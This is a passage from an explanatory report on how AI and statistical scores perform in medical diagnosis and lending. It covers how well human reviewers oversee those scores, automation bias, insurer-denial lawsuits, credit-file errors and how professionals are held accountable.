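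In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, including two versions of Jev, on 8,742 cases from 15 medical datasets. Jev's accuracy on clinical judgements from text was about 75% to 77%, close to that of the leading models. On tasks that involved measurements, such as heart-rate readings, its accuracy was only 36% to 39%. On one of these datasets it scored below 28%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.5%. The NEWS2 chart on the hospital ward consists almost entirely of measurements, so a decision model looks like a poor replacement for it.

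Du and colleagues also let the models abstain. Jev abstained in about 4.5% of cases, and its accuracy on the rest rose by at most half a percentage point. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with "none of the above", Jev missed the change in about three in ten questions it had previously answered correctly.

### What a stated 90% is worth

A score of 90% can correspond to different levels of accuracy on different tasks, though users will probably assume it always means the same thing. Jev's answers with scores of 90% or higher were right 93.4% of the time on exam questions and 75.9% on difficult diagnoses. Across all 15 datasets in the study by Du and colleagues, about 80% of such answers were right. In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked Jev whether passages of text answered a search query, and human assessors agreed with Jev on only 66% of the passages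 it scored above 90%.

Users can correct much of this if they have labelled cases. Zhuang and colleagues fitted a formula with two adjustable numbers, one that stretches or squeezes the probabilities and one that moves them all up or down. They fitted it on 2,257 passages that people had judged, and the correction still worked on a later year's queries. Du and colleagues found that asking about each possible answer separately, then rescaling the results, raised the accuracy of answers given a probability of 90% or more to between 90% and 97%. However, far fewer answers received probabilities that high, and many of those came from the easier datasets.

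The threshold for flagging a case also matters. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives every faulty case a score of 40% and every sound case 10%. The model separates them perfectly but would catch no faulty cases at the usual threshold of 50%. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which covered 37 public datasets, reports a similar but less extreme result. When asked to spot text written to hijack an AI system, Jev was very good at ranking attacks above other text but missed half of them at 50%. Its probabilities for multiple-choice questions were well calibrated overall, but its yes/no probabilities often needed a different threshold for each task.

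The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to one, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. In 32 of 480 pairs, both probabilities fell on the same side of 50%, so software using that threshold would have accepted both statements or rejected both. An open model in the same study did worse. Even with Jev, a bank could occasionally reach a different decision if it asked whether an applicant would default instead of whether the applicant would repay.

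### Jev on credit and money laundering

Evidence from finance is thinner. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev classified the tone of financial news correctly 73% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how accurate it would be in lending. In *JevRisk*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test, using real loans from the lenders Home Credit and Lending Club, and invented bank customers to test the detection of money laundering. Ordinary code first computed warning signs based on regulators' guidelines, such as an instalment at least five days late. Jev then estimated the risk from these signs and the customer's details, without any labelled examples to learn from.

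| Test | What counted as high risk | AUC from counting warning signs | AUC with Jev | AUC of the best model trained on all labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | Payment difficulties | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.720 |
| Lending Club | Default or write-off | 0.574 | 0.651 | 0.681 |
| Money laundering | The bank's own risk rating | 0.830 | 0.923 | 0.957 |

Jev roughly matched or beat conventional models trained on 1,000 labelled customers. That could help a new lender with few past loans, but an established bank with tens of thousands would do better to train its own model. The money laundering result is the most impressive and the hardest to interpret, because Jev was predicting a bank's ratings of invented customers, and nobody knows how well those ratings would identify real launderers.

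The credit results are modest in practical terms. About 81 in every 1,000 Home Credit applicants had payment difficulties. If a lender refused the 100 of those 1,000 whom Jev ranked as riskiest, it would catch about 16 of the 81 and turn away 84 people who would have had no payment difficulties. The best conventional model would catch about 24. Both are much weaker than the invented model that caught 60 defaulters with 150 refusals, although Yang and colleagues left out the credit bureau scores that a real lender would use.

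A design choice that barely changes overall accuracy can also affect individual applicants. The system used Jev to estimate the probability that an applicant would have difficulty repaying and, separately, the probability that their occupation was risky, then multiplied the two. A labourer and a police employee each had one warning sign, and Jev estimated their chances of difficulty repaying at 52% and 20%. After the occupation question, their final scores were 0.187 and 0.010, so the labourer's was nearly nineteen times the police employee's. Across all the Home Credit applicants, the occupation question raised the AUC from 0.627 to 0.628. Yang and colleagues did not test the system for bias between protected groups, and Jev's output does not include reasons for its judgements.

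The multiplied score is only a ranking, so a lender could not compare it directly with a break-even point such as 9.1%. The lender would first have to convert the scores into probabilities using loans with known outcomes. Lending Club's data, like most lenders' records, contain only approved loans, so the conversion would be least reliable for the kind of applicant the lender usually refuses.

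## Whether a human reviewer keeps judgement in the decision

Banks and hospitals often respond to worries about wrong scores by having a person check them, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. How well a check works depends on the reviewer's circumstances. For example, if an applicant's card issuer never reported a credit limit, a loan officer needs time to open the file and evidence from outside the score, such as a card statement, to catch the mistake. The officer also has to know how the scorecard treats a missing limit, have the authority to approve the loan anyway, and trust that the bank won't hold the decision against them. If the officer lacks any one of these, they will probably confirm the refusal.

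Researchers have mostly tested reviewers who had nearly all of these advantages, and the results are still mixed.

### Radiologists with a better-than-average adviser

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history (doctors' notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and some with both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by how closely each answer agreed with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

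By that measure the software, which saw only the image, did better than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the software's answer, their estimates moved 18.3% closer to it, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The flat average conceals two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the software was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when its probability was somewhere in the middle. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how radiologists revise their opinions:

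log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before)

The evidence term is the logarithm of how many times as common the AI's output is among patients with the condition as among those without it. A perfect reasoner would have b, the weight on this term, and d, the weight on their own estimate, both equal to 1. The best fit for the radiologists was b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's output is six times as common among patients who have it. If the two opinions were independent, the correct estimate would be 60%, but the fitted formula gives 32%.

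The radiologists also treated the software's opinion as separate from their own, although the two overlap because both are based on the same image. This mistake did harm, whereas giving good advice too little weight only wastes it. A probability of 30% may be higher than the average for all patients, so it looks like fresh evidence of disease. But for a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow, it can be a reason to lower the estimate. When the software's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates where a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

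The software dates from 2019, and newer systems are more capable, but greater accuracy would not by itself correct how people combine a system's output with their own judgement.

### Why a pair can do worse than its better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. In tasks where participants chose from fixed options, as a loan officer does, this second gap was 0.27.

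The shortfall came from experiments in which the AI alone did better than the human alone. One research team tested different tasks using the same screen layout and an AI that was equally accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

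Vaccaro and colleagues examined systems that combined people and machines, and in more than 95% of them the person made the final choice. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Someone who can't recognise a fake review is less able to notice when the software has misjudged one, so some of that person's corrections turn right answers into wrong ones.

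At the car lender described earlier, underwriters did worst on complex loans, where the machine still performed well. Giving them a veto over those loans would probably lower accuracy, which is a problem for banks that use people to oversee their best models. The suppliers who adjusted credit limits for obscure private firms, by contrast, could improve accuracy because they could know things about a customer that the scoring company didn't.

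Medical research often reports more positive results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits for teams of clinicians and AI, usually on short-term measures of a single task. This is compatible with the finding that teams can do worse than the AI alone, since they may still do better than the clinician alone. The review also found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

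Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers design experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled results. Only 10 included conditions that told participants the right answer after each case, and participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session. When participants got explanations of the AI's output but no right answers, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants got both, the pair did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty around that figure includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

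If feedback does matter, hospitals have an advantage over lenders, because they usually learn much sooner how a case turned out.

### Following bad advice

The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment mostly gave the machine's output too little weight. Clinicians can also make the opposite error, called automation bias, by accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have made them doubt it.

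Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammogram classifications that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Showing reviewers a machine's reasons does not reliably stop them from following its errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. They were right 73% of the time unaided. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. It still fell by 9.1 points when they also saw an image showing what the model had relied on, which should have exposed the bias.

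*Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a 2026 review, recommends teaching clinicians about the errors AI makes, but training has limits. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Doctors who saw advice from a language model with errors planted in half of the cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw error-free advice.

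There is less evidence about lenders. In the field experiment, loan officers made better decisions after researchers encouraged them to question the AI, which suggests that they had been deferring too much. A likely reason, raised by the recruiting director in the interview study, is that the workplace rewards agreement.

### Whether the skill survives

A reviewer who rarely works without the machine may lose the ability to check it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Zhou (2025) reviewed the study critically in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

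Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 but continued to perform some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Hospitalist reports that the share fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

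Nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier and later periods, and Zhou points out that the two groups differed. It is also unclear whether the later patients who went without the software were chosen at random. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the difference in sex doesn't explain the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill and treats the result as an early signal.

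Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) then looked for the same effect in a Norwegian trial and didn't find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, they followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using the software. They counted examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

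| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had help. Adjusted for differences between patients, their later results were about the same as before. The experienced doctors' results barely changed, which is compatible with a modest loss of skill but hard to reconcile with one as large as the Polish estimate.

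Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may be a habit of attention that fades once doctors stop using the software. That would be good news for a doctor who moves to a hospital without it, but less so for a reviewer, who has to notice the machine's mistakes while using it every day. The Norwegian study could also have missed some loss, because trainees improve with practice anyway, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

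Learning with AI does not necessarily harm trainees' skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six people.

### Denials that doctors signed

Two disputes over US health insurance show what review can become when an insurer controls the reviewers' time and incentives.

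In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing claim denials in batches. A program called PXDX first flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not accept for the diagnosis given. According to internal records that the reporters obtained, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

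PXDX gives no score, and Cigna says it isn't AI, but it is still relevant because software selected the outcome and a qualified person with full authority confirmed it. Cigna replied that the program speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the program doesn't deny anyone care because it runs after treatment, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

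Customers sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that its doctors had not really reviewed their claims. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. The customers' health plans had said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge thought it plausible that signing batches of denials broke that promise. At this stage a judge assumes the customers' account is true and does not decide whether it is.

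The second case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported on the legal complaint that UnitedHealthcare used flawed AI to deny care to older people with Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of US public health insurance for people over 65. The case is named after Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. His family says that the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days and that they paid for his care until he died.

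The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth expected employees to keep patients' stays close to the tool's prediction, and that it disciplined or dismissed those who did not. If that is true, the reviewers had expertise and formal authority but faced a penalty for using them. The complaint also alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, which news reports often repeat. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, so it excludes denials that nobody appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says that its medical directors make them under Medicare's criteria.

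Independently of the lawsuit, the staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews in those years, but the figures don't measure how much of the rise came from nH Predict.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them. He kept those based on the company's own plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that by late September 2026 UnitedHealth had also been required to disclose internal information. That information may show how often reviewers departed from the prediction and what happened to reviewers who did. The court has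 so far ruled only on which claims can proceed and what evidence the company must hand over.

### Laws that require a clinician

Several states have responded by requiring a clinician to make the decision. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The Act also requires insurers' software to use the patient's medical history, not just data about groups. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

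A doctor signed every denial in Cigna's process, so a law that asked only for a clinician's decision might have accepted those signatures. Arizona's law comes closer to describing what a reviewer has to do, but enforcing it would require evidence such as time records and the notes the director read. None of the three laws sets a minimum time for a review.

State laws like California's also have limited reach. State insurance law generally doesn't govern the plans that large US employers fund themselves, which cover most insured workers, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. A law like California's would not have protected Lokken. Federal rules already require a physician or another suitable professional to review Medicare Advantage denials on medical grounds, so the dispute there is about whether the review was real.

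### Oversight as cover for a weak system

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms, which the evidence doesn't support. Such a policy reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a system that would otherwise have met resistance, then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green calls this a loophole that lets agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). The reviewer may become the moral crumple zone described earlier.

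*Humanwashing*, whose title adapts "greenwashing", extends the complaint to companies that use phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without saying what the human does. The phrase comes from engineering, where a loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back, but a loan decision has no such return path. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who sees the phrase to ask what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence supports the claim.

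They also see a legal incentive to add a reviewer. The European data protection right that Huq questions covers only fully automated decisions, so a firm that adds a reviewer may avoid it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

*Humanwashing* goes too far in citing the meta-analysis as a sign that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. In the pooled experiments, human-AI pairs fell further behind the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but they still did better than people alone. In the hotel review task, the software raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%. The paper is also an argument about language, and it doesn't measure how often firms mislead anyone.

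Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it. He does not conclude that agencies should drop the reviewer. His proposal would require evidence that reviewers are effective, just as for scores. A bank could report how often loan officers overrule the scorecard. An override rate close to zero would suggest either that the scorecard is excellent or that the review changes nothing. The bank could find out which by including files with known errors among those the officers review.

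### Designs that keep a separate judgement

Having reviewers record an opinion before they see the score leaves evidence of their own view. It can also make them work harder. Paravisini and Schoar (2013) found in a randomised trial at a bank that lends to small businesses that credit committees put in more effort and got more done when they knew a score would appear later. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) with 199 participants, designs that made people stop and think reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants liked those designs less. Ji objects that research of this kind concentrates on the professional and neglects whether the person being judged can question the decision.

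Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the software's assessment still have trouble combining the two opinions. In one version of the X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the software and later assessed them again with it. Agarwal and colleagues report that their main findings held across the versions.

A formula can instead combine the doctor's judgement with the software's. In the X-ray experiment, a statistical blend of the radiologist's unaided estimate and the software's probability had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the software alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar result from more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models did better than either did alone, because people and models made different mistakes. Under this arrangement,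 the doctor supplies an opinion but no longer makes the decision. The hospital would have to answer for the formula, since no individual doctor chose the result.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer to divide the cases. They calculated which X-rays to leave to the software, which to give to a radiologist alone, and which to a radiologist who can see the software's answer. For one common finding, the software would handle almost all cases if a missed case cost less than about $100. If a missed case were very costly, radiologists would take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the software's answer. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the best division made fewer costly errors and saved about $4.90 of a radiologist's time per patient. These are calculations from the experiment, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the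 hard cases.

Dividing cases between software and people works only if the software gives low confidence ratings to the answers it is likely to get wrong. Jev made many mistakes with high confidence on difficult diagnoses, and a hospital that sent doctors only Jev's low-confidence answers would have missed them. People could estimate how common such errors are by checking a random sample of the high-confidence answers.

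A sample would still miss most individual mistakes, including some that a model cannot detect. The applicant with the unreported credit limit gets a low score even if the scorecard is perfectly calibrated, and nothing in the calculation marks the case as uncertain. A loan officer could find the error by comparing the file with a card statement, but the applicant is the person most likely to have that statement.

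## What scoring does to the people who are scored

Few people check their credit file until a lender refuses them, and by then the same record may have affected their rent, insurance and job applications. Scoring also affects doctors, claims reviewers and loan officers, because their employers can now compare each decision with a machine's.

### Errors in credit files

US credit bureaus build their files from records that lenders and debt collectors send them. A bureau matches each record to a person by comparing names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers, some of which are missing or mistyped. If it requires an exact match, it leaves out some genuine debts, but if it accepts a partial match, it can put a father's unpaid loan in the file of a son with the same name. Other errors occur when a lender keeps reporting a debt the customer has paid, or when a thief borrows in someone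 else's name.

A 2012 report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has the best figures on how common credit file errors are. Researchers helped 1,001 people check their files at the three national credit bureaus, and 26% found an error that could have affected their score. After disputes, 21% got at least one file changed, 13% saw their score change, and about 5% moved into a less risky category that might have earned them a cheaper loan. About 200 million Americans have credit files, so 5% would be around 10 million people. The study probably missed many errors in borrowers' favour, since few people dispute those.

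The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires a bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" in its reports about a person. Someone who sues over a mistake normally has to show that the bureau's procedures were unreasonable, not just that the report was wrong, and courts weigh the harm an error can do against the burden of preventing it. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion report flagged him as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and a jury found that this fell short of the standard.

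The standard applies to the facts in a report, not to predictions based on them. If every entry is true, the bureau has done what the Act requires, even if the score is badly wrong about the applicant.

### One file, many decisions

Landlords, insurers and utility companies also use credit scores, according to *Screening & Scoring* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group. *Screening & Scoring* lists employers too, but the national bureaus sell employers a version of the credit report without a score.

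Each new use of a credit score needs its own evidence, because a score that predicts missed loan payments may not predict anything else. Car insurers have some evidence, since the FTC found in 2007 that insurance scores built from credit files predicted claims. The evidence for tenant screening is weaker. Mary Louis, a Massachusetts woman with a housing voucher, lost an apartment in 2021 because of a score from the company SafeRent, despite references showing that she had paid rent on time for years. She sued, arguing that the score relied on her credit history and did not account for the voucher, which would have covered much of the rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 without admitting fault.

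A bad credit record can also make it harder to earn the money to repair it. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, used a Swedish rule change that removed some people's past defaults from their files sooner than others'. They estimated that an extra year with a default on file reduced employment by 3 percentage points.

Patients face similar problems with records they have never seen. Maia Szalavitz reported in Wired in 2021 on a woman with severe pain whose doctors stopped treating her after software called NarxCare rated her at high risk of misusing drugs. NarxCare calculates its scores from prescription records. The woman concluded that her records included opioids and sedatives that vets had prescribed for her dogs.

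### Changing behaviour to suit the score

Borrowers who know what raises their score can work towards it, which is often good for everyone. Someone who pays down a credit card gets a better score and is also a safer borrower.

Other changes raise the score without lowering the risk. In the 2000s, US companies charged people to be added as "authorised users" on a stranger's well-managed credit card, so that the card's history appeared in the buyer's file. FICO announced in 2007 that its next formula would ignore such accounts, but it later kept counting them, with safeguards, because many married people depend on a spouse's card for their credit history.

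Newer lenders use facts that are even easier to change. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* cites research in which customers without a financial app on their phone were about 25% more likely to default. Installing an app takes a minute and doesn't help anyone repay a loan. If every applicant installed one, the lender could no longer use it to tell them apart. The lender therefore has a reason to keep what it measures secret, so a more accurate score can come with a worse explanation. Applicants who don't know what counts may change their online behaviour at random, or feel they must always consider how it looks to a lender. The chapter also predicts that companies will start selling people a better-looking digital footprint.

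### Answering for results or for reasoning

Professionals can answer for their decisions in two ways. Under outcome accountability, an employer judges a loan officer by how many of the loans they approve are repaid. Under process accountability, the employer judges how the officer decided, for example whether they checked the applicant's documents and gave sound reasons.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think most carefully when they know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and process, has a legitimate reason to ask, and has not revealed its own view. They tend to agree with the audience when they know what it thinks, and to defend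 what they have already done when they learn only afterwards that they must explain it.

An AI recommendation on the screen can easily break one of these conditions. If a manager usually backs the system, the reviewer knows the audience's view before opening the file.

Lerner and Tetlock's review favours process accountability, but later experiments suggest that its benefit depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgement on simple tasks, where each fact counts separately, as in a loan scorecard. The advantage did not extend to tasks where the meaning of one fact depends on the others, which is common in diagnosis.

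The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) called for careful field trials before anyone relied on accountability to improve intelligence analysts' work. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes something close to such a trial, a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. The researchers told some participants that they would be judged only on accuracy, some only on method, and some on both. Half of the method score came from habits that had accompanied accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the participant's written reasons.

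The pooled forecasts of people judged on accuracy had a Brier score of 0.277, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. The score was 0.297 for people judged on both accuracy and method, and 0.330 for those judged on method alone. However, the explanations from the method-only group were more useful to other forecasters. People in a separate comparison who were not held accountable did much worse, at 0.411, but they were not well matched with the other groups.

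Participants in Chang and colleagues' study learned how a question had turned out about three times a month, while a lender may wait two years for an outcome. The participants also had no influence over the events they forecast, whereas a surgeon can lower the death rate among their patients by turning away people who are likely to die.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon at the bedside can notice risks that databases don't record.

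*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether surgeons responded by choosing healthier patients. Death rates among people who had the operation were not enough to tell, because they leave out anyone a surgeon turned away. The study therefore also followed elderly patients admitted with heart attacks, whom hospitals can hardly choose because they arrive as emergencies. It compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

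Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those in other states. Their hospital costs in the year before surgery, a rough measure of illness, fell by about 4% to 5%. There was no such fall among heart attack patients. More heart attack patients had bypass surgery, but all of the increase was among the less ill.

Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker. As supporters had hoped, the report cards made sicker patients more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the policy left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

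Other researchers dispute that surgeons avoid sick patients. *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients* summarises Laurent Glance and colleagues' study of 189 New York surgeons from 1997 to 1999, which found no evidence that the better surgeons avoided high-risk cases. But the study covered only people who had the operation, so it missed any patients whom every surgeon had refused. It also began several years after the period Dranove and colleagues studied, and surgeons may have adjusted by then.

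*The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that patients who picked a top-rated surgeon or hospital from the latest ratings report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. Good ratings did not bring in more patients, but surgeons whose patients had the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice.

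Surgeons may also improve because they learn how they compare with their colleagues. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found that Pennsylvania surgeons responded four times as strongly to news about their own performance as to the effect on profits. This suggests that a hospital could get much of the benefit by showing surgeons their results privately, and that surgeons would then be less tempted to turn away sick patients. But the Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012) concludes that report cards change both quality and patient selection only when they are public.

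### Fifty cases

Even without any selection of patients, luck has a large effect on an individual's results. Suppose a doctor makes the right diagnosis 90% of the time and an auditor checks 50 cases. The expected number correct is 45, with a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 2.1 cases, or 4.2 percentage points.

A doctor who is right 90% of the time will usually score between 82% and 98% in an audit of 50 cases, a range of about two standard deviations either side of 90%. If a hospital audits 20 equally accurate doctors this way, there is a 93% chance that at least one will score 84% or less, and a 91% chance that at least one will score 96% or more. A manager who saw only the ranking might retrain the lowest scorer and promote the highest. To narrow the range to 2 points either side of 90%, the auditor would need to check about 860 cases per doctor.

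Rare outcomes make the problem worse. The 189 New York surgeons each did roughly 100 bypass operations a year, and 2.2% of patients died. A surgeon with exactly average skill and average patients would have an 11% chance of no deaths in 100 operations and a 7% chance of five or more. If all 189 fit that description, about 13 would have at least five deaths in a given year. Dranove and colleagues note that small samples strengthen the incentive to avoid sick patients, because a few deaths due to bad luck can ruin a surgeon's reputation.

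### Using an AI as the answer key

Software can check far more than 50 cases, so employers may be tempted to grade professionals by how often they agree with it, and more so as it improves. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, and *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) gives its accuracy as 83%. If a hospital graded doctors on those cases by their agreement with the tool, a doctor who was always right would score 83%, and one who copied the tool would score 100%.

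*Enhancing chest radiograph interpretation* describes a study of radiology practice in which software compared radiologists' finished chest X-ray reports with its own reading and found discrepancies in 21.1% of cases. If the radiologists had been graded on agreement with the software, they would have scored 79%. But an outside radiologist, supplied by the software's vendor, confirmed a clinically relevant miss in only 0.9% of the discrepancies, or about two per 1,000 X-rays.

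Disagreements are much more useful as a reason for someone to look again. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes a system that sent a scan for human review when the AI flagged a problem that the radiologist had not reported and nobody had looked at the AI's result. Out of more than 111,000 CT scans, the system sent 46 for review. The radiologist had missed a real problem in 26 of them and had been right in the other 20.

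Records of disagreements between radiologists and AI can be used to judge either one. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that logs these disagreements to monitor AI, according to ACR's *PA House Passes AI Healthcare Legislation*. At a European radiology congress in March 2026, some radiologists worried that their disagreements could be used against them. *ECR: What's the follow-up when radiologists reject AI findings?* (Carey, 2026) quotes the radiologist Hugh Harvey, who answered that trends matter more than single cases. He said that if a whole department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI has a problem, but if one radiologist does, "maybe you have a problem with that radiologist". This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but the outlier could also be the only person noticing the AI's mistakes, and a hospital can find out only by checking the scans.

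The clearest allegation that an employer graded people on agreement with a tool concerns nH Predict, in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. Complaint* (2023) alleges a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the news site STAT reported the same figure as an overall target at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. If a manager applied the target to one employee with 20 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, the employee could exceed the 400-day total by only four days. Giving one patient an extra week would then require sending others home earlier than predicted.

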